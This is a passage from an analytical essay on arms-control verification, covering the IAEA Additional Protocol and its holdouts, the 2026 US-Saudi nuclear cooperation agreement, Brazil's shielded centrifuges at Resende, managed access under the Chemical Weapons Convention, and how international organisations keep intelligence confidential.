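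Compulsory inspections can backfire in this model. A weak state that can't hide its weakness has a stronger incentive to arm, whereas one whose strength is in doubt gets some protection without arming. Under some conditions, both states are better off without inspections. This only partly answers Carlson's criticism of holdouts. A government that deters its enemies through doubt may have no weapon, but it wants other countries to believe that it might, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to reassure them.

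A state with nothing to hide can also be attacked for refusing to disclose. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a stronger country that wants to attack a weaker one only if the weaker one has a bomb or is close to having one. The weaker country could open its facilities to prove that it has none. Some governments would rather be attacked than do so, because giving in would do too much damage to their standing at home or abroad. The stronger country can't tell which governments these are, and it relies on intelligence that is right more often than not. Under some conditions, the stronger country attacks after a refusal even though the weaker country has built no bomb and the intelligence correctly reports this.

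### Telling the motives apart

Better intelligence reduces this danger, and Jelnov and colleagues find that a stronger country with highly accurate intelligence is less eager to attack. Even an imperfect source can help distinguish violators from innocent refusers. In the earlier example, suppose a source is right 80% of the time for both groups. Among the 240 refusers, it would correctly flag 40 violators and wrongly flag 38 innocents, so the probability of guilt would be about 51% for a flagged refuser and about 6% for a cleared one.

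A refusing state's conduct is also evidence. If a government says it fears for its centrifuge designs but still refuses inspections with the machines covered, its explanation becomes less believable. That fear also can't explain keeping inspectors out of a site with no centrifuges. A state that refused the protocol but gave up enrichment would lose much of the option that worries Carlson. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment on its territory in 2009 and agreed to the protocol. Saudi Arabia has resisted both, so Carlson's suspicion is better founded there than for holdouts in general, although enrichment is also valuable as a bargaining chip.

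A guilty government can imitate some of an innocent one's behaviour, for example by welcoming inspectors to sites where there is nothing to find. An offer of inspection helps distinguish the two only if the inspection could expose a violation.

Verifiers have more options once a state has joined. For AI agreements, Baker and colleagues suggest that inconclusive evidence could trigger a focused investigation, with the verifier temporarily sampling more data centres, chips or workloads, or interviewing more employees. If doubts remained, it could use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. Pausing declared computing would show that no violation was continuing there, but the economic cost could be high. Baker and colleagues also note that permanent commissions where members can discuss their doubts have helped in arms control. Investigations and pauses burden an innocent member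 more than routine checks do, so a refusal at this stage is weaker evidence of guilt unless the verifier has also limited what the extra checks reveal.

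## Which states accepted the IAEA's wider inspections, and which refused

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha, a research complex they had been visiting for years. They had missed it because their job was to account for declared material and they had little scope to look at anything else.

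Safeguards at that time were designed to catch diversion, in which a state removes material from its declared stock. Iraq had mostly built a separate programme and declared none of it. The Additional Protocol of 1997 was meant to give inspectors a chance of finding such programmes. Every government has since had to decide whether to accept it, and their decisions are probably the best record of how states respond to demands for more disclosure.

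### What the protocol adds

Besides the material and facilities it already declares, a state under the protocol must describe nuclear research that uses no material, its uranium mines, its production of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can compare these accounts with one another and with trade records. For example, a state that had imported the special steel used in centrifuge rotors but reported no work on centrifuges would have to explain the discrepancy.

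The protocol also lets inspectors visit more places. The Arms Control Association explains that ordinary inspections cover only sites with nuclear material, and uranium ore does not count as nuclear material, so a state can keep inspectors out of its mines. Under the protocol, they can visit mines, laboratories and centrifuge factories. If part of a state's account is inconsistent, they can also ask to visit a place it has not declared. Defence ministries probably like this power least, since the place might be a military base.

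Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site and want to see another building. Two hours is long enough to lock away documents but not to remove a hall of centrifuges. Inspectors can wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, and a laboratory may find particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone. The protocol also allows wide-area sampling, in which inspectors test air, water or soil across a region for signs of a plant whose location they don't know. The IAEA's governing board has to approve the procedures first.

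The protocol is voluntary, but a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement that adopts one has to accept every measure in the IAEA's standard text, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises can choose which measures to accept, and each has its own version for its civil programme. The all-or-nothing rule stops other states from negotiating away measures that would expose them, but it also means that a state that finds even one measure unacceptable has to refuse the whole protocol.

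### Who has joined

At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* gives a total of 143 protocols for the same date because it includes India and the five recognised nuclear powers. By the end of June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 protocols in force, 138 of them in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Arms Control Association still listed 144 in September 2026, so membership has almost stopped growing.

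If fear of disclosure were the main obstacle, states with no nuclear facilities should be the keenest to join, because inspectors would have so little to see. The figures suggest the opposite. Carlson's 55 members out of 65 states with nuclear facilities come to 85%. Subtracting these from the overall figures leaves about 83 of 123 states without facilities, or 67%. (The two counts come from different sources and dates, so the second percentage is approximate.)

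States without nuclear facilities have little to lose or gain by joining, and other governments have less reason to press them. Some also lack the staff to complete the legal work. Benin and Timor-Leste have no nuclear industry to conceal, but Benin signed a protocol in 2005 and only brought it into force in 2019, and Timor-Leste took almost 15 years.

The main benefit a state gets from the IAEA itself is a stronger conclusion about its compliance. If a state has only the basic agreement, the agency can conclude that its declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If it also has a protocol, the agency can eventually conclude that all its nuclear material did, which means it has found no sign of a hidden programme. The IAEA reached this broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 eligible states in 2024. Morocco received it for the first time that year, although its protocol had been in force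 since 2011. A state can therefore bear the disclosure costs for years before it receives the full reassurance.

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that sustained effort by the United States explains much of the support for nuclear agreements, and that countries closely tied to the American-led order needed less persuading. Her cases include Japan, Indonesia and Egypt. Japan had more to reveal than almost any other non-nuclear-weapon state, since it had plants for both enrichment and reprocessing, yet its Additional Protocol was in force by December 1999. Indonesia signed its protocol and brought it into force on the same day in September 1999. Egypt, which has a far smaller nuclear programme than Japan, has never signed one.

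How much a state had to reveal does not explain these three decisions well. Ties to the United States explain Japan's choice better, but they can't explain all three, because Egypt refused the wider inspections despite receiving large amounts of American military aid for decades.

### Six holdouts

By the end of 2024, Algeria, Belarus and Malaysia had signed a protocol but not brought it into force. The six best-known holdouts are Brazil, Argentina, Egypt, Syria, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Of these, only Brazil has an obvious industrial secret to protect.

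**Brazil** has refused the protocol, objecting that the NPT imposes unequal obligations. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out any extension of the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament, which the treaty also calls for. Many governments share this complaint but have joined the protocol anyway. Unlike most of them, Brazil enriches uranium with centrifuges it developed itself, which it has partly hidden from inspectors at its Resende plant. Its navy is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Under the protocol, inspectors could ask to see where Brazil makes its centrifuges. It's hard to tell how much of the refusal comes from the objection to unequal obligations and how much from the wish to protect this technology. If Brazil is mainly worried about disclosure, disarmament by other states would not resolve that concern.

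**Argentina** has fewer objections of its own. Since 1991 it and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear material through a joint agency, ABACC, which ended decades of suspicion between them. Argentine governments have been reluctant to accept the protocol without Brazil because that would make Brazil look isolated. They can also argue that neighbours who inspect each other already provide unusual assurance, although ABACC accounts for declared material and so gives less assurance against a hidden programme. If Brazil joined, Argentina would probably follow.

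**Egypt** justifies its refusal by pointing to Israel, which has never joined the NPT and which most governments believe has nuclear weapons. Egyptian governments have long said they will not take on further obligations while Israel has none. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, which left it with less to offer in exchange for Israeli concessions, and the protocol is one of the few things it can still withhold. Egypt may also have wanted to conceal nuclear work, since the IAEA reported in 2005 that it had failed to declare some nuclear material and experiments, but these were small. Bargaining is the better explanation, and less intrusive inspections would not change Israel's position.

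**Syria** also cited Israel, but it had a much stronger reason to fear inspectors. In 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the desert, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that it had very likely been a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency needed access to undeclared sites like this one. Concealment therefore explains the refusal under Bashar al-Assad, whose government fell in December 2024. His successors have been more open to inspectors, but Carlson still listed Syria as a holdout in August 2026. The new government may have more urgent priorities in running a ruined country.

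**Iran** has applied the Additional Protocol twice without ratifying it. It signed in December 2003, after its secret nuclear sites were exposed, and cooperated voluntarily until early 2006, when the IAEA's board referred it to the UN Security Council. It applied the protocol again from January 2016 to February 2021, under the 2015 nuclear deal. Both times, Iran stopped during a confrontation, which suggests that it treats inspectors' access as something to trade.

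Iran's stated objection is that other governments must not single it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026). This is a weak argument against the Additional Protocol, which 138 other non-nuclear-armed states have accepted. It is a stronger argument against demands that Iran stop enriching uranium, since the NPT lets members enrich under safeguards. There is also a serious possibility that Iran is concealing nuclear work, because it ran a secret weapons effort before 2003. The American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites led Iran to suspend more of its cooperation and gave it a military reason to hide whatever equipment survived.

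**Saudi Arabia's** refusal of the protocol is the hardest to explain by concern about disclosure, because the kingdom has very little nuclear technology for anyone to copy. It has explored for uranium and has a completed research reactor without fuel. The Arms Control Association complains that the US government's own proliferation assessment does not adequately explain the refusal. Saudi Arabia wants a much larger programme than it has now. Its energy minister said in 2019 that the kingdom wanted to produce, enrich and use its own uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Those ambitions are consistent with either of the other suspected motives, bargaining and keeping a weapon possible.

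### Making the protocol a condition of supply

Suppliers can make joining more valuable by refusing to sell nuclear technology to holdouts. The main attempt came from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member states coordinate their export rules. In 2011 they agreed that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have an Additional Protocol in force.

The United States had pushed for this rule, but the group decides by consensus, and two of the protocol's holdouts, Argentina and Brazil, were members. The final wording allows sales to a state that does not yet have a protocol if it is applying suitable safeguards with the IAEA, including a regional system of nuclear accounting such as ABACC. The exception kept both countries in the consensus, but it also removed an incentive to join the protocol, and ABACC does not provide the same assurance as the protocol.

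The rule is also not binding, and it covers enrichment and reprocessing but not ordinary reactors. Russia, for example, is building four power reactors in Egypt, and an Argentine company built Saudi Arabia's research reactor. The rule has little effect on a state that can develop the technology alone, as Brazil did with its centrifuges. It most affects a country that needs foreign help with enrichment and can't get it outside the group.

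The United States has a separate way to press countries to accept the Additional Protocol, because its companies can export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have a "123 agreement" with it, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The act sets nine conditions for these agreements, but the protocol is not one of them. After the protocol became available, the United States concluded agreements with Argentina and Brazil that did not require it. It also negotiated one with India in 2006, when India had no protocol. Under a 2020 defence law, a president who wants an agreement without the protocol must now explain why in a report to Congress.

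The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is the most successful case. In a 2009 123 agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and agreed to adopt the Additional Protocol. American officials came to call this combination the gold standard. The UAE had no enrichment programme to dismantle and wanted reactors quickly, so it gave up less by accepting these terms than Brazil would have. The UAE can also ask to renegotiate if another state in the region gets a better deal.

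### The US-Saudi agreement

American negotiators long sought the same terms from Saudi Arabia. As a senator, Marco Rubio co-wrote a bill that would have made them compulsory, but it didn't pass. In November 2025, the Trump administration told Congress that it would settle for separate safeguards negotiated between the two countries, and Rubio, as secretary of state, later recommended an agreement without the original terms. The two countries' energy ministers signed the agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026.

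The agreement would run for 30 years and could lead to the construction of American AP1000 reactors, a project worth tens of billions of dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), emphasised the opportunities for American companies, which a November 2025 framework had described as Saudi Arabia's partners of choice.

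Enrichment in Saudi Arabia depends on a two-year joint study of whether it would be commercially viable. If the study supports it and both governments agree in writing, a plant using American technology could produce uranium containing up to 5% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, which is enough for most power reactors. The limit could rise to 20% after a second study. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach the 90% typical of weapons. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

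According to press reports, Americans would build and run the plant as a "black box" that Saudi staff could not enter. If the study came out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could reportedly pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. Some of these terms may be in two confidential letters that the administration shared with Congress.

The IAEA would carry out the extra inspections at the joint sites, which the agreement calls "covered sites". These are the main differences from the protocol:

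| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Places inspectors can visit at short notice** | Nuclear sites and related places across the country | Covered sites only |
| **Notice** | 24 hours, or two hours if already on site | The same |
| **Uranium mines and mills** | Included | Apparently left out if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| **Research without nuclear material** | Included | No access to Saudi research sites of this kind |
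| **Undeclared places** | Inspectors can request access | No clear right of access; the two governments consult the IAEA if doubts remain |
| **Environmental samples** | At specific places, and over wide areas if the IAEA's board approves | At specific places only |

Saudi Arabia has agreed to inspections at two hours' notice in the most sensitive plants it may ever have, so it can't be refusing the protocol out of a general dislike of inspectors. The places it has kept closed are those where Saudis would work without Americans. It may have withheld access to undeclared places for fear of exposing military bases, but that can't be why it withheld access to the mines, which have little military value beyond the uranium itself.

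Questions also remain about existing sites. According to the US proliferation assessment, Saudi Arabia denied reports of a plant built with China to process uranium ore, and declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah. The Arms Control Association, a strong critic of the deal, still finds no evidence that the kingdom has violated the NPT. The gaps may also exist simply because the agreement covers only joint projects, and the American side had less reason to ask about anything else once it had dropped the protocol.

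### The IAEA chief's defence and the critics' case

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has defended the arrangement. Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026) reports that in September he called the protocol the "ideal setup" but said his inspectors would have very similar powers for enrichment, reprocessing and uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. By 18 November he was calling the result "very satisfactory" for this particular agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

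Grossi has an interest in the matter, since he is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States not to veto him. His defence is still largely correct for the activities he named, provided they take place at covered sites. But it doesn't answer the critics' main objection, which is about sites that aren't covered. In a recent report on Iran, Grossi himself wrote that without the protocol the IAEA could not credibly rule out undeclared nuclear activities there. Inspectors face the same limit in Saudi Arabia, although Iran's record of secret work makes it more alarming in Iran's case.

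The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) connects this gap to enrichment. Saudi Arabia could learn something about centrifuges even from a black-box plant, through the joint study or the information its nuclear regulator would need. Saudi engineers could then do centrifuge research without uranium, and inspectors would have no right to see it. The government could also seize the plant in a crisis. The association's complaint about wide-area sampling is weaker, because even under the protocol inspectors can't use the technique without the board's approval.

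Supporters of the deal often reply that Russia or China would otherwise help Saudi Arabia with fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association doubts this because both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines discourage enrichment sales to states without the protocol, and neither has sold the kingdom such technology. That argument is good for enrichment but weaker for reactors, which the guideline does not cover and for which Saudi Arabia had already sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. If the realistic alternative was a foreign reactor under basic safeguards, the American deal adds inspections. Critics instead compare it with the UAE's terms, and it concedes much more than those did.

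The deal may matter more for its effect on other states than for its effect on Saudi Arabia. Iran can now ask why it should accept the protocol and a long halt to enrichment when its rival has to accept neither. The UAE could use its renegotiation clause. Other suppliers could cite the American exception when they want to sell enrichment technology to friendly states. Governments that joined the protocol partly because others were joining now have slightly less reason to be glad they did.

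### The agreement in Congress

The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. House Democrats introduced such a resolution in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*), and Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, also Democrats, introduced another in October. Some Republicans also have doubts. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy as saying that he was not comfortable with the agreement and did not expect it to happen anyway.

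In early December, Senators Merkley and Markey expected the Senate to vote within days on a resolution to block the Saudi nuclear agreement. The resolution is unlikely to pass both houses, which Republicans control until January, according to Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). The agreement is therefore still on course to take effect in December, as AGSI expects.

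Nuclear trade may not start even then. The IAEA's board must approve the safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work can begin. President Trump has also said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text of the agreement doesn't include that condition, and Saudi officials have avoided arguing about it.

Democrats will control both houses from January, and the two senators have promised to seek more restrictions. Congress could pass a law allowing exports only if Saudi Arabia adopted the protocol, much as it once attached conditions to nuclear exports to China, though Trump could veto that too. Such a law would test the bargaining explanation. A government holding out for better terms might sign to get the reactors, while one that wanted to keep inspectors away from undeclared sites would be more likely to buy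 them elsewhere.

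## How inspection regimes protect trade secrets and sensitive reports

In 2004, Brazil, the holdout with an obvious industrial secret, disagreed with the IAEA over how much inspectors had to see of that secret at a new uranium enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Brazil accepted that ordinary safeguards covered the plant. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections*, Brazil's ambassador to the United States said the only question was how the safeguards would apply.

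### What Brazil covered at Resende

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so plants connect many of them in cascades. The rotors have to run at this speed for years, and much of the engineering skill goes into the bearings that hold them. Brazil's navy designed the Resende centrifuges. According to a Brazilian description reported by TerraDaily, magnets suspend the rotor at both ends, while other designs use them at only one end.

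When IAEA inspectors visited the unfinished plant in early 2004, panels stood in front of the centrifuges. Morrison reports in *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present* that the panels hid both the rotors and their casings. The IAEA at first wanted to see everything. Brazil instead offered to let inspectors test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, as well as the surrounding area, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*.

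According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil also reportedly doubted that two hours' notice of a surprise inspection would be long enough to cover the sensitive parts, so it wanted to cover them permanently. Both sides could cite the safeguards agreement, which requires the IAEA to preserve technological secrets and request only the minimum information it needs, but also gives the agency the right to do what verification requires.

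On 19 October, three IAEA officials saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves, while panels hid other components. Inspectors returned in mid-November, and on 25 November the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle with Brazil. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* reported that he was confident it would allow "credible inspections" and still protect what was commercially sensitive.

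The terms are confidential, but according to press accounts, Brazil made the panels smaller and accepted more surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades. Squassoni and Fite add that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first four cascades but had to redesign the casings for later ones. Brazil began feeding uranium gas into the plant for tests in February 2005.

### How measurements can replace a view of the machines

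Inspectors can check an enrichment plant as a closed box, because uranium that goes in has to come out. Suppose an operator feeds in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 0.711% is uranium-235, and declares a product enriched to 3.5% and waste containing 0.3%. If P is the weight of the product and W the weight of the waste, two equations must hold:

P + W = 1,000

3.5P + 0.3W = 0.711 × 1,000

The solution is about 128 kg of product and 872 kg of waste. If the operator removes 10 kg of product, the total weight falls short by 10 kg. If the operator secretly removed 1 kg enriched to 90%, the total weight would hardly change, but 0.9 kg of the 7.11 kg of uranium-235 that went in would be missing, and samples of the product and waste would show the loss. Inspectors can do this weighing and sampling without knowing anything about the bearings.

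Milhollin and Palmer (2004), in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, object that the accounting covers only uranium the inspectors know about. If a hidden pipe fed extra uranium into the centrifuges and another carried the product away, the declared amounts would still add up, and the plant would merely seem less efficient than it was. They also worry about measurement error, which grows with the size of the plant.

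The hidden pipe is the stronger of these points because uranium supplied through it would not have to stay within the measurement error. If measurements had a combined error of 0.2%, an operator handling 200,000 kg a year, roughly what a large power reactor needs, could divert about 400 kg unnoticed. Milhollin and Palmer estimate that a bomb takes about 3,000 kg of uranium feed, so diverting enough for one this way would take more than seven years.

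The settlement therefore looks sensible. Brazil uncovered the piping, where connections could reveal a hidden supply, but not the bearings, which contained the disputed secret.

| Way to cheat | What could reveal it | Effect of the panels after the settlement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing declared uranium | Weighing and sampling what enters and leaves | None |
| Enriching beyond the declared level | Samples, and changes to the piping | Small |
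| Feeding in undeclared uranium | A view of the pipes, and surveillance at the feed and withdrawal points | Reduced, because the pipes are visible |
| Understating what the plant can produce | Assessing the centrifuges themselves | Still a problem |

Squassoni and Fite note that critics also see the last gap in the IAEA's approach to other centrifuge plants, where it doesn't verify the capacity of individual machines either. Unannounced inspections help because an operator can't be sure of disconnecting a hidden pipe before inspectors arrive. Peixoto's *Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (2010) lists cameras at both of Brazil's enrichment plants, radiation detectors at the smaller one, and unannounced inspections that the IAEA and ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine agency, carry out jointly or separately.

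The arrangement has continued since the dispute ended. Resende had ten cascades running by late 2022, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Brazil signs contracts for expansion of its uranium enrichment plant*. In December 2025, ABACC was still training its own and IAEA inspectors in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants.

### Was the secret genuine?

Brazil said its centrifuges were 25% or 30% more efficient than existing ones, but outsiders couldn't test that claim without seeing what the panels hid. Some critics replied that Urenco, the European enrichment consortium, had tried the same bearing design and dropped it as inefficient. The commercial stakes also look small. Brazil expected to save $10–12 million a year on fuel from a plant that cost about $180 million, and it did not plan to export fuel until 2015.

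Milhollin and Palmer doubted that Brazil really feared a leak, because the IAEA had long protected commercial secrets. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the agency was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities. Milhollin and Palmer suspected that the panels hid the origin of the centrifuge design. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco. German prosecutors wanted him for selling blueprints to Iraq, and there was evidence that he and others had also helped Brazil. An inspector who knew Urenco's machines might have recognised the design.

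Some evidence supports Brazil's claim that it was protecting trade secrets. The navy had shielded centrifuges at its pilot plant for years and the IAEA had accepted this, so the panels at Resende followed an existing practice. The settlement is stronger evidence, because Brazil let inspectors see the pipes, which a government that meant to divert uranium would have most wanted to hide, and kept only the bearings hidden.

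Brazil was therefore probably protecting the machine's design, not hiding a diversion of uranium. But it would have bargained the same way whether the design was copied or its own invention, so the settlement doesn't reveal which it was. National pride may also have inflated the secret's value. Squassoni and Fite consider prestige a prime motive for Brazil's nuclear fuel programme, and President Bush had proposed in February 2004 to keep enrichment technology from countries that didn't already have it. The IAEA could settle without resolving these questions because its task at Resende was to account for the uranium.

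The concession also created a problem for the verifier. Even diplomats who did not suspect Brazil of wanting a bomb complained that it was setting a bad precedent, and Milhollin and Palmer warned that Iran could demand the same treatment because the NPT gave no legal ground for treating the two countries differently. Negotiators can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on rules for every member that set out how equipment may be covered and what the member must provide in return.

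### Managed access in the chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enter private factories. The inspectors need this access because many ingredients of weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a solvent for inks and dyes, but a single reaction turns it into mustard gas.

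Chemical companies helped design the inspections they would face. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, advised negotiators through the 1980s. Industry representatives from many countries backed a ban on chemical weapons at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Governments also ran trial inspections at working plants, including one in West Virginia, where companies learned what inspectors would ask for and diplomats learned which requests caused trouble.

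Britain tested surprise inspections at its own military sites and found that it could admit inspectors even to very sensitive buildings if it could cover some things first. The United States had proposed in 1984 that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at any time, but it retreated from that position in 1991, partly out of concern for its own secret sites. Negotiators settled on managed access as a compromise.

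Routine inspections cover declared plants. Inspectors give 48 hours' notice at plants that handle the more dangerous ingredients and 120 hours at most others. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. In a challenge inspection, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances and their ingredients. It can ask the inspectors to visit a random sample of buildings instead of all of them. In exceptional cases, it can let only one inspector into a particular room.

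A state that withholds full access has to make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way. For example, a company might refuse to show the control panel that displays its recipe but let inspectors take a sample from the reactor. Instruments can run in a "blinded" mode, in which they compare the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and show only the matches. This lets inspectors find out whether a nerve agent is present without learning what the company makes.

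The treaty's confidentiality annex governs how the OPCW handles information. The OPCW may request only what it needs, must classify sensitive material, and can show it only to staff who need it for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, and a commission hears disputes about breaches. Unlike the covers and blinded instruments, these rules protect secrets that an inspector has already seen.

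The convention has 193 members, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea are among the few states outside it. The OPCW carries out about 240 industry inspections in a normal year and has completed more than 4,000 since 1997. Roughly 5,000 plants are liable to inspection, so the average plant can expect a visit about once in 20 years. Industry may tolerate the system partly because inspections are so infrequent.

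Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention also protected a country's chemical trade. The convention has banned members from trading some chemicals with non-members since 2000, and during the American ratification debate in 1997 the industry estimated that staying out would put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk. Even so, Congress barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad and allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

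Companies have been willing to accept managed access, but there is much less evidence on whether inspections would catch a determined cheat. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the strictest part of the system has been tested only in exercises. Syria joined in 2013 and concealed part of its programme, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons. Routine visits to declared plants were unlikely to prevent that.

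### Why the same approach failed for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nearly as many members as the chemical treaty but no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required declarations of biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, occasional visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. It borrowed managed access from the chemical treaty and gave the host of a routine visit a good deal of discretion over what to show.

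The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said further changes could not fix it. American officials argued that it would endanger commercial secrets and biodefence work while doing little to catch violators. They also feared it would weaken export controls. The objections about secrecy and detection together match the earlier numerical example in which no level of checking suited both sides.

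The American drug industry opposed routine visits, and its concern for trade secrets was real. A few cells of a company's production strain may be enough to grow more, which makes the industry's secrets unusually easy to carry away. But European countries with large drug companies of their own were ready to accept the protocol, so fear for trade secrets can't fully explain the American refusal.

Biodefence explains more of it. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do it. The government called this work defensive and legal, but other countries could easily have read it differently. Managed access, such as putting a cover over a machine, does very little for a government when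 the secret is that the project exists. A violator would also want this kind of secrecy.

In the export dispute, Iran and some other developing countries wanted the protocol to restrain the Australia Group, in which mainly Western suppliers coordinate their controls on materials that could help make chemical or biological weapons. These countries saw the controls as discrimination against treaty members, while the United States saw them as a necessary barrier. Less revealing inspections would not have changed either side's position, and they would have done little to persuade a US administration that was sceptical of new arms control treaties in general.

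Even without these quarrels, the chemical inspection method would have worked poorly for biological weapons. Inspectors at a chemical plant can test for a list of known substances, and a militarily useful stock usually weighs tonnes. Dangerous microbes, however, occur in nature, and vaccine makers have good reasons to grow them. A violator could keep a tiny sample, sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrived and grow a new stock later. A clean result would therefore reassure other members much less, and inspectors would have to look further into the company's work to make it more convincing. The same difficulty places biotechnology in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone". Drug companies also had less reason to accept inspections because, unlike the chemical companies, they had no exports under threat.

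### Organisations that can keep a secret

Governments that detect cheating also have secrets to protect. A government may know from a spy or a satellite that another state is cheating but say nothing, because publishing the evidence would reveal how it was obtained. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. It arises when a state or firm would gain from revealing what it knows about its own or another party's compliance, but others would use the details to harm it. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Serb forces went back to destroy the evidence.

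Removing the sensitive details rarely solves the problem, because an accuser usually has a stake in the result and, as Carnegie and Carson point out, a conclusion without sources looks like manipulation. Sharing the details only with close allies doesn't work well either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme, but it may also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

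Disclosure can also expose firms' trade secrets. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its shipbuilders' costs, saying that competitors could use them. The EU could not tell whether this was true or whether the figures would have proved the EU's case.

Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that receives the evidence privately, has its experts check it, and publishes only the conclusion. It needs secure storage, rules about who sees what, and a reputation for impartiality. Governments may share evidence with it even if there is some risk of a leak. Suppose a government would gain 10 if a violator were exposed and lose 40 if its evidence became public. The government would not publish the evidence itself, but would share it with an organisation that had a 20% chance of leaking it, because the expected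 loss of 8 is less than the gain. At 30% the expected loss is 12, so the government would not share the evidence.

In interviews, officials told Carnegie and Carson that leaks were rare. One admitted that members assumed a few states skilled at cyber espionage could read some of his organisation's files, but the system kept everyone else out. This evidence calls for some caution because officials have reason to vouch for their own security and may never learn of a successful theft.

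Confidentiality rules are common in international organisations. Carnegie and Carson studied 106 of them, according to a review of their book (*Briefly Noted*, 2021), and found that almost half had some procedure for protecting sensitive information. The International Monetary Fund, for example, sorts sensitive banking documents into three levels of secrecy.

Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, tested whether procedures for protecting sensitive information change behaviour. They collected new data on the intelligence that governments gave the IAEA and compared it with the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. After the agency began protecting intelligence better, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. World Trade Organization members likewise supplied more business information after reforms to protect it, and trade cooperation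 improved in the industries concerned.

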